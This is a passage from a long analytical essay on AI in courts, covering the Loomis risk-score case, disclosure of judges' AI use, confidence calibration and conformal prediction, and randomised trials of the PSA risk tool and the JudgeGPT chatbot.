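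According to the study's summary, the method reveals violations in explanations that look reasonable. But the researchers created the contradictions in the test by reversing the outcome, and few readers would miss the contradiction in a letter that grants benefits because the applicant earns too much. A harder test would use notices that cite the wrong income limit or leave out an exemption. The record of the main example lists two limits, $1,354 and $2,082, which apply under different rules. The man's income exceeded both. If he had earned $1,700, the solver's answer would have depended on which limit the software had extracted.

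The researchers say that the method does not establish whether the decision was right. It also cannot show what produced the decision. The notice would pass even if a caseworker disliked an applicant and then found a valid reason to refuse him. The explanation of the burglar's 30-month sentence would also pass, because both of its reasons are lawful.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known court case about a secret risk score is that of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the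 crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him on the two charges to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score was based on data about groups and took his gender into account. An expert witness for the defence added that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

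In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. The court reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected any wrong answers in it. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including how often the police had arrested him (12 times). The court also reasoned that he could have argued that other facts made the score misleading.

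The court attached conditions to the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge of four things:

- The developer has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
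- The score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

The court's answer is convincing for the facts listed in the report, which Loomis could check, but not for their weights, because he couldn't check how much each fact counted toward the score. If a software error had counted each arrest twice, he could have confirmed that the figure of 12 was correct and still received the wrong score. The judge learns from the four warnings that such errors are possible, but the warnings don't help anyone find one.

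The conditions also rely on the judge's own account of the decision. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that independent factors supported the result. He may well have been right, but his claim is harder to test than language model output stating that a cue was ignored, because nobody can repeat his decision without the score.

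When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, the State of Wisconsin (2017) replied that a court may consider a risk assessment but may not base the sentence on it. The Court declined to hear the appeal, which left the Wisconsin decision in place.

### Is a persuasive opinion enough?

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks that how a system reaches its decision need not matter. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he imagines a contest in which human evaluators compare a program's opinions with those of judges. If the program's opinions are regularly at least as persuasive, and the system is secure against tampering, he would in principle accept it as a judge. He argues that people already evaluate judges by what they write, because nobody can observe their thinking directly.

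The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that this debate has focused too much on outputs. He thinks the rule of law also depends on the process, including explainability, answerability (someone has to answer for the decision) and reciprocity between the judge and the judged. He does not rule out that AI could properly replace a judge in some settings. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the related argument that in a democracy the people who decide should themselves be subject to such decisions, since a program, unlike a judge, could not one day be a defendant.

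An opinion written after the result was settled tests both views. Suppose the four-line program sets the burglar's sentence at 30 months, and a language model then writes an opinion about his convictions and the family at home. That opinion could win Volokh's contest, but the same model could write an equally persuasive one for 24 months from the same two facts. The models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test likewise argued soundly for opposite results. The man therefore cannot learn from the opinion why he must serve the extra six months, and evaluators who read one opinion at a time would not notice this problem.

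Volokh's supporters can reply that judges' explanations also omit things that influenced them, as they did with the defendant's likeability in the war-crimes experiment. Winter (2022) argues in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that AI has to be better than human judges, not perfect. AI may even do better than judges on explainability, because a tester can change the burglar's address and run the program again to see whether the result changes.

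Evaluators in Volokh's contest should therefore also see how the result changes across many versions of a case, along with the opinion in each. That would answer much of the objection about explainability, but not the one about answerability. Someone still has to take responsibility for the 30 months, and the developer, the court administration and the judge who signs could each blame the others.

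Judge Rodriguez in Texas sometimes uses AI only to draft a ruling after he has decided the case. He is answerable for the decision, but the draft may give better reasons than the ones that persuaded him, and it would be easy to sign it. A judge can guard against this by writing down the main reasons before asking for a draft and then comparing them with the reasons in the draft.

### What the parties are told

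A party cannot question an AI system's reasons without knowing that the court used one. California's rules rarely require courts to disclose this. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires each court that permits generative AI to have a policy requiring disclosure if the final version of a work for the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". An earlier draft would have required disclosure when AI produced a substantial portion of the content. Under the adopted wording, a court employee who adds one sentence to ten pages written by AI does not have to disclose that AI was used.

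That rule covers court staff, but it covers judges only for tasks outside their "adjudicative role", a term it does not define. Under a separate standard for tasks within that role, judges should "consider whether to disclose" their use of AI in content for the public, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has complied.

*California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (Mihalovich and Johnson, May 2026) reported on the pilots of Learned Hand's tool in Los Angeles and Riverside counties. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs knew the tool was being tested on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said the tests used motions that judges had already decided, but the contract allows tests on live cases. The court's executive officer said six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool mainly for research, summaries and help drafting tentative rulings. In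 Riverside, attorneys mainly use it to draft research memos for judges. The parties would not normally see these memos, so even a rule about public documents would not cover them.

Sarah Smith, the Illinois judge who uses CoCounsel, chose to disclose more. Her first standing order on AI, which HeplerBroom's *An Illinois Court Responds to Hallucinated Cases* dates to September 2025, requires lawyers to tell the other side if they use AI to answer written questions, summarise client records or generate evidence. The state's supreme court recommends that judges not require lawyers to disclose AI use, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Supreme Court Provides Guidance on AI Use in Legal Proceedings*. Smith told National Law Review that it would be unfair to expect disclosure from lawyers and not from herself.

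Her addendum of August 2026 therefore describes her own practice. It says she may use AI for administrative work and drafting, such as editing text and summarising materials, but never delegates a decision to it. Parties in her court learn in advance that she uses AI and what she says she will not use it for. Parties in the California pilots may not learn this. But the addendum describes her practice only in general, and a party who suspects that an AI summary left out a key document would also need to know whether she used a summary in that case and what it contained.

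Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* proposes a middle course in which courts publish what their AI products can do and the safeguards on their use, and judges consider disclosure in a particular case when the use goes beyond what the parties might reasonably expect. Most parties would probably expect a judge to use a search engine, but perhaps not a tool that drafts the ruling. The judge would still have to guess what the parties expect.

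## Uncertainty: confidence scores and referral to a judge

A judge has no time to check every AI output closely, so it would help if the system referred to her the cases it is likely to get wrong. Many systems can attach a confidence score, such as 90%, to each answer, but the score is useful only if it matches how often the system is right.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. When a well-calibrated system states 80% confidence, it is right about 80 times in 100. To check this, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence and works out the accuracy of each group. Suppose a system has classified 200 past appeals as admissible or inadmissible:

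| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | none |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each group m by its number of answers, n:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.08. The ECE does not show the direction of the error, so testers also compare average confidence with overall accuracy. This system's average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 73%, so it is overconfident by eight percentage points.

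A low ECE does not guarantee that a confidence score is useful for referral. A program that reported 73% confidence for every one of these appeals would have an ECE of zero, but the judge could not use its score to choose which appeals to check.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. Their confidence fell too little as questions became harder, so they were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, for example, they were 34.2% confident, but the true probability of success was 9.6%. If legal questions follow the same pattern, confidence scores will be least trustworthy in hard cases, where a judge most needs them.

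A model's confidence score also depends on how the software asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it reduced the overconfidence, and court software could do this without retraining the model.

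### Doubt about facts, law and competence

A confidence score of 60% can have different causes. Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant who says he paid the rent in cash. If the landlord denies receiving it, the doubt concerns the facts, and more evidence or the burden of proof will settle it. If both agree that the landlord gave notice by text message, but the statute requires written notice, the doubt concerns the law, and somebody with authority has to decide whether a text message counts as written notice. If the home is a houseboat and the model's training data contained hardly any houseboat leases, the doubt concerns the model's competence, and a judge who knows such leases might find the case easy.

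*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) explains why entropy, a common uncertainty score, combines the disagreement to be expected among experts with a model's uncertainty about what those experts would say. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The study separates the two components with a small statistical model fitted to answers that experts have already given. In a test on real human disagreement, ranking items by the second component alone made better use of a limited budget for expert labels than ranking by total entropy, though a simple rule based on counts did as well. The distinction matters to a court because more training data can reduce the second component but cannot settle a disputed point of law.

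Conflicting evidence may not lower the confidence score. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes models that grade claims and stay confident even when some evidence supports a key point and some refutes it. In the rent dispute, a model might be 95% confident that the tenant did not pay, despite his sister's testimony that she saw him hand over the money. The study proposes allowing "conflicting" as a separate answer and having another program decide whether to release the model's verdict.

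### Setting a threshold

Abstention is a system's refusal to answer, which sends the case to a person. The simplest method is to set a threshold and refer every case whose confidence falls below it. Two numbers then describe the system: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. For the 200 appeals above, they are:

| Groups the system answers | Coverage | Risk |
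|---|---|---|
| 95% only | 50% | 15% |
| 95% and 75% | 80% | 22.5% |
| All | 100% | 27% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. The lower the curve, the better the system separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) gives a simple rule: if an undetected error is N times as bad as an unnecessary review, automate a case only when the chance of error is at most 1/N. If an undetected error is 20 times as bad, the limit is 5%, and the system should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. The rule assumes that the confidence scores are well calibrated, but in the table, answers with 95% confidence were wrong 15% of the time, three times the limit.

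A single threshold can also affect groups differently. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention can widen existing accuracy gaps between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that in sentencing, women and people from racialised communities may trigger more referrals because the training data contain fewer cases like theirs. Judges would then sentence them without the system's help more often. Whether that harms them depends on how well judges decide alone, and the referral itself may influence the judge. In one medical experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who knew the AI had abstained missed more conditions.

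### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. The court chooses how often the set must contain the actual outcome, and the method works with any model that scores outcomes. Suppose the court wants 90% and has 99 decided cases that the developer did not use in training.

1. For each case, the software computes an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.
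2. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here n is the number of cases and α is the permitted share of misses. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new case, it computes the error score that each outcome would have and keeps every outcome at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.65. If the model gives dismissal a probability of 80% and success 20%, the error scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so the set contains only dismissal. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the set contains both outcomes and the case goes to a judge.

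The method works because a new case from the same source as the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, its score is no higher than the cut-off. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the full proof, which requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new law that changes how courts decide would break this assumption.

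The 90% is an average over all cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are hard. If the sets contain the actual outcome in 95% of the routine cases and 70% of the hard ones, they miss 40 + 60 = 100 outcomes and meet the 90% target exactly. But a litigant with a hard case faces a 30% chance that the set omits the actual outcome. The court could compute a separate cut-off for hard cases, but it would have to recognise them in advance and have enough past hard cases to use. With fewer than nine past cases in a group, the method must return every possible outcome to meet a 90% target.

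The guarantee also averages over all the sets of 99 cases that the court might have used. With any one set, the true rate could easily fall between about 83% and 95%. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a stricter guarantee, under which most such sets would reach the target.

A set that contains both outcomes of a yes-or-no question always counts as correct, although it doesn't help decide the case. In Saka's test on 200 Strasbourg cases, with a 90% target, the sets based on Claude Opus 4.8's scores contained the actual outcome 91% of the time. But only about half of the sets contained a single outcome, and the reported figures imply that about 14% of those were wrong. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 90% coverage for a product that is wrong in about one in seven of the cases where it gives a single answer.

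Prediction sets are more informative when there are more than two outcomes. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) uses three, so a set containing two of them still rules out the third. However, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds no clear account of how such sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

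### Split votes in Strasbourg

In most tests, a case has one official outcome and nothing shows how close it was. The European Court of Human Rights, however, publishes its judges' votes. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) collects them for about 11,000 cases, containing 17,604 complaints under particular articles of the Convention. The judges split on only about 7% of the complaints. In about 60% of the split votes in seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented.

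The researchers trained a small language model, LegalBERT, to predict violations from the facts and the articles the applicant relied on. It did worse on complaints that divided the judges (an F1 of 54%) than on unanimous ones (69%). But among the split complaints, how hard a complaint was for the model had no detectable correlation with how evenly the judges had divided (−0.07). The test set had only 112 split complaints, so the study could have missed a modest correlation.

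Xu and colleagues then distinguished two kinds of calibration. In the first, a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and in the second, its probabilities match the judges' votes. To improve the first, they used temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant chosen on separate cases. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the model's answer.

| Complaints | ECE before scaling | ECE after | Distance from the votes before | Distance after |
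|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Split | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Scaling nearly removed the calibration error on unanimous complaints, but it moved the probabilities further from the votes because it lowered the model's confidence even though the judges had all agreed. On split complaints, scaling brought the probabilities closer to the votes, but the researchers attribute this to a flattening of all the probabilities rather than to better modelling of the disagreement. Training the model on the vote shares reduced the overall distance between probabilities and votes only slightly, from 0.262 to 0.258.

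The two aims can conflict even for a perfect model. Suppose the judges find a violation by four votes to three in each of 100 cases. If the model can recognise these cases, it must give a probability near 100% to be calibrated to the official outcome, but 57% to be calibrated to the votes. The first number is useful to a lawyer advising a client, and the second to a court deciding which cases need a full panel.

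Legal importance was a poor predictor of disagreement. Votes were slightly less divided in the cases that the court had selected as key, and experts suggested to the researchers that the court prefers to give that status to decisions on which its judges agree. Votes were slightly more divided in cases against countries with high democracy scores, and more clearly so when the applicant was vulnerable. Most trial judges sit alone and leave no votes, so a trial court that wanted to measure disagreement this way would have to give several judges the same files.

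*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studied abstention on cases from the same court. Larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. The best confidence estimates came from running a model repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the results, which takes more computing. The models tested were far smaller than today's language models.

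### Tests on newer models

Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested two models on 100 Strasbourg cases with a violation and 100 without. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.21 for GPT-5.5. Given one case of each kind, the models assigned a higher probability of a violation to the case that had one 83% and 85% of the time, respectively. A program that only counted words did so 84% of the time. All three were given the court's own account of the facts, which can hint at the outcome.

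Combining scores by formula made the calibration much worse. In one case, domestic courts had rejected a man's paternity claim as out of time without considering the child's interests, and the Strasbourg court found a violation. Claude scored nine paragraphs of facts from 0.56 to 0.97, all leaning towards a violation, with an average of 0.79. A standard Bayesian formula combined these scores into a 12% probability of a violation, because it started from the 90% rate of violations in the training data and treated every paragraph that scored below 0.90 as evidence against one.

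Saka's final system decided only 14% of 1,000 cases. It was right in 96.8% of those, and it referred 96.3% of its would-be errors to a person. The language models had scored only 200 cases, so these results must come from the program that counted words. About 90% of the 1,000 cases involved a violation. The system did not reliably control errors in the rarer cases without one, where the error rate exceeded the promised limit in 46% of the trials.

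A system can catch more of its errors by deciding fewer cases. In the 200-case test, adding the formulas to Claude raised the share of errors caught from 69% to 87%. But the error rate among the cases it decided rose from about 14% to 22%, because it decided only a fifth of the 200. A court should ask a vendor for both coverage (the share of cases the system decides) and risk (the error rate among those cases).

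In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer products 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| Product | Correct | Errors | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

A threshold of 9 would have caught none of Meta AI's errors. One problem depended on whether a 2018 amendment applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled on this in 2022 but recalled the ruling in 2024, leaving the point unsettled. Meta AI treated it as settled, with a confidence of 10. Instructing the products to act as a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict may have encouraged such scores. John and colleagues do not present their figures as a formal measure of calibration.

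*Commit or Abstain?* tested whether models detect when the correct answer is missing. Each of its 5,314 questions quotes an American judgment that cites an earlier case, and asks which of five statements describes the earlier case's holding. In 1,670 questions the researcher replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, and every question offered "none of these" as a sixth option. When no statement was correct, six language models chose one of the five 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each option, did so 30% of the time.

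However, Jev also wrongly chose "none" for 26% of the questions that had a correct statement, compared with less than 8% for each of the six language models. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the six, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices where no statement was correct, but rejected at least 660 more correct statements. That is about five unnecessary checks for each wrong citation avoided. A judge may well accept that ratio, since looking up a case takes minutes and a wrong citation can end up in a judgment. Accepting Gemini's answers only when a model of Jev's type agreed with them cut Gemini's wrong citations by half.

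Some evidence suggests that models express uncertainty where they should. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had models and people classify the reasoning in court opinions and dissents. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model answered "hard to say" where a person had chosen a side. The models expressed uncertainty about the same aspects of the opinions that the people disagreed about.

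### What testing can rule out

Suppose a court tests a system on 300 independent cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 1%. The court can therefore rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 wrong decisions in 100,000 similar cases.

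For larger tests without errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of cases. To bring the 1,000 possible errors down to 100, the court would need about 3,000 cases without an error. Small tests rule out very little, so GPT-5's perfect score on eight versions of the choice-of-law problem would be compatible with an error rate of up to 31%, even if the versions had been unrelated cases. Saka gives an upper limit of 7% for 25 cases without an error, but at 95% confidence it is about 11%.

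A system that abstains needs a larger test set, because only the cases it decides count towards its error rate. If it decides 14% of cases, it needs more than 2,100 test cases to produce 300 decisions.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones. Rewording one case 300 times does not produce 300 independent cases. A random sample can miss a rare type of case. If one case in 200 involves a litigant who lacks the mental capacity to sue, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none (0.995³⁰⁰). The system could then pass the test even if it gets every such case wrong.

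### Does a divided case have a correct probability?

All these methods compare a system's answers with a correct one. If 60 out of 100 judges would decide a dispute for the tenant and the system reports 60% for the tenant, that figure is exactly right as a forecast of what a randomly assigned judge would do. It is much less clear what the figure would mean as the probability that the law favours the tenant.

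*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) contrasts two views of legal uncertainty. The classical view is that the law always has an answer and uncertainty is only a lack of knowledge. If so, the system's 60% confidence score could be too high or too low, but counting how many judges agree would not prove it, because the majority can be wrong. The later view is that some hard cases stay open even when all the relevant facts and law are known, so in those cases there is no right answer for the 60% to refer to. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* similarly argues that judges who ask a model for the ordinary meaning of a word are already assuming that one correct answer exists.

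Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, try to avoid the problem by testing predictions against a known answer. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked language models and people to predict it from the rest of the text. The models were right 88% of the time, practising lawyers 59% and lay people about half the time. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual. A developer could check confidence scores against hidden terms like these.

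Arbel and Hoffman argue the models could probably also recover many terms the parties would have agreed on but never drafted. This is plausible for standard commercial deals, but their method cannot test it because there is no drafted term to compare with the prediction. If the parties would have disagreed about the term, there may be no agreed term to recover.

A system that decides cases would still need a rule for such disputes. The burden of proof provides one when the facts are in doubt. If the law is in doubt, always following the majority of judges would be consistent, but it would settle an open question without any court having considered it. It would be safer to refer a case to a judge whenever judges would probably disagree about it, even if the system is sure which side most of them would take. This requires predicting disagreement accurately, and LegalBERT's results on the Strasbourg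 votes were not good enough for that.

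## Human oversight: what a reviewing judge catches

Referring a case to a judge helps only if she corrects the system's mistakes. How many she corrects depends partly on how the court divides the work between her and the system.

### Deciding, approving and hearing appeals

A judge can decide the case herself and use AI for parts of the work, such as producing a summary or a risk score. The AI output may still influence her while she is making up her mind.

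A judge who approves AI drafts starts from a finished proposal and has to find its mistakes. Unless she goes back to the case file, she can find only mistakes visible in the draft.

A court could also let the system decide most cases and have a judge review only those that the system refers or a party appeals. Errors in all the other cases then stand. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for all these arrangements, although each leaves very different errors uncorrected.

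Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 eviction judgments and 10% of the drafts reach the wrong result. The reviewing judge corrects 60% of the wrong drafts, but she also changes 2% of the correct ones to a wrong result. That leaves 40 of the 100 wrong drafts in place and spoils 18 of the 900 correct ones, so 58 final decisions are wrong, or 5.8%. If a share e of the drafts is wrong, and the judge catches a share c of those and spoils a share s of the rest, then

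final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The review removes almost half of the errors, leaving 5.8% of cases wrongly decided. But the court also needs to know how often the judge would be wrong if she decided the same cases without AI. The drafts help if her error rate would be 8%, but if it would be 5%, they add eight wrong decisions per 1,000 cases.

A more accurate system leaves the judge fewer errors to correct, but she can still spoil good drafts:

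| Wrong drafts | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 2.4% |

At these rates, the review adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 3.2% of the drafts are wrong. A court might keep the review anyway, because somebody has to be accountable for the decision.

Now suppose the judge sees only 200 of the 1,000 decisions, on referral or appeal, and these include half of the wrong ones. At the same rates, she corrects 30 errors and adds 3, which leaves 73 wrong decisions, including 50 she never saw.

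All these rates are invented. Researchers can measure how AI affects real judges by giving them its output in a randomly chosen set of cases and withholding it in the others.

### A risk score in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed such an experiment. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local factors, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

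The judge received the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues, who first reported on the experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), believed it was the first randomised trial of how such scores affect real judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. Their counts give these shares:

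| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, but it barely changed how often the judge demanded cash bail and did not significantly improve accuracy. A decision counted as accurate if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have missed court or reoffended on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would have done neither.

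Nobody knows what the people who faced cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but random assignment still makes it possible to compare errors with and without the PSA. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 650 people who stay out of trouble and 100 who don't. With the PSA, the numbers are 640 and 90. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, so about 10 more of them must have faced cash bail unnecessarily with the PSA. But 10 fewer signature bonds went to people who caused trouble. The total number of errors is therefore about the same in both groups, even though that total is unknown.

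The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined the decision, so Ben-Michael and colleagues applied its recommendations to the same cases to estimate what would have happened. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge had demanded cash, the outcome is unknown, so they calculated the best and worst possible results. Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. The PSA alone also had a significantly higher overall error rate for new violent crime.

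The comparison for violent crime is somewhat unfair to the PSA. Only 5% of the cases led to a new violent crime, while the formula recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases because it also factors in the other two risks. The county could make the recommendations more lenient by changing the formula, so the result is stronger evidence against this formula than against the scores it uses.

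Which arrangement is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge alone did better than the PSA alone if one unnecessary demand for cash bail is counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongly granted signature bond. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. Given the PSA's inputs, Llama 3, a language model from Meta, also made harsher decisions than the judge.

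These are interim results from one county, covering around 40% of the cases in the trial. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, so what the judge learned from one kind of case may have affected decisions in the other. Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from the Utah trial to develop better decision rules.

The Dane County result is compatible with the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a machine-learning program chose better than the stricter judges, because the PSA is a much simpler tool. But the Dane County trial does show that a court cannot assume a score will improve decisions just because a judge has the last word.

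### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means checking a machine's output too little. Frequent agreement with the machine isn't enough to show this bias, because a judge who always follows good advice is usually right. To measure it, a researcher has to compare decisions in the same cases with wrong advice and with no advice. If judges are wrong in 10% of the cases on their own and in 25% when the system recommends the wrong result, the bad advice raises the error rate by 15 percentage points.

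*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores and finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. Judges often override the recommendations, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. In one laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

Judges who frequently override recommendations do not necessarily override the right ones. In Virginia, judges' departures from the tool were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state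 address, which predicted little about the defendants' behaviour. Judges using risk scores may therefore make more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

Anchoring is harder to detect. Even an irrelevant number can pull a judgment towards it. In a German experiment from 2006, Englich and colleagues had legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled three chose about five.

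Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, cite a later experiment in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. The same experiment found no effect of precedent, which makes the comparison less striking.

Counting overrides would miss anchoring. Suppose a judge would have chosen 24 months on her own. The system proposes 36, she thinks this is too harsh, and she settles on 30. The court's records show that she overrode the system, but it still added six months to the sentence.

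The research on risk scores is also a weak guide to AI-drafted judgments, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out of their review. A risk score is a number or short recommendation that the judge weighs against everything else she heard. A draft judgment also contains a selection of the facts and the reasons for the decision. A judge who disagrees with a draft has to rewrite it, which is more work than departing from a score.

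### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment with a language model in courts took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report on JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built for the country's trial judges. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieval from about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups:

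| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | comparison group | comparison group |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and practical assignments. Judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources. Judges who took this training used JudgeGPT far more than those who had access but took only the general course.

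Mehmood and colleagues estimate that in a district with median exposure to JudgeGPT and targeted training, the courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. They compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024, which was about 20% in the median district. They did not compare the three groups for this estimate because the court statistics cover whole districts and end in December 2024, before two of the groups began the general course in February 2025. Since the judges counted in that share received both the chatbot and the training, the estimate cannot separate their effects.

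The increase is also surprisingly large for the amount of use. If 20% of the judges produced all of it, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases, or about 440 extra a year for a judge who decides the average of 115 a month. But the judges with targeted training entered only a little over 200 prompts each in about 40 weeks, so each prompt would have to account for about two extra cases.

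The course may have made judges more efficient in other ways, or the trained judges may have helped their colleagues. Districts with more trained judges may also have improved for unrelated reasons, although they looked similar to the others beforehand. The researchers randomly reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times and rarely found an effect as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The finding that courts resolved more cases is more credible than the exact size of the increase.

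In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information, mostly explanations of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the outcome and asked JudgeGPT to write or edit the text. In another fifth, judges asked it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. Although the researchers designed JudgeGPT as an assistant, in this last group of prompts the judge was closer to reviewing a machine's proposal.

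### Why appeals and text scores are weak evidence

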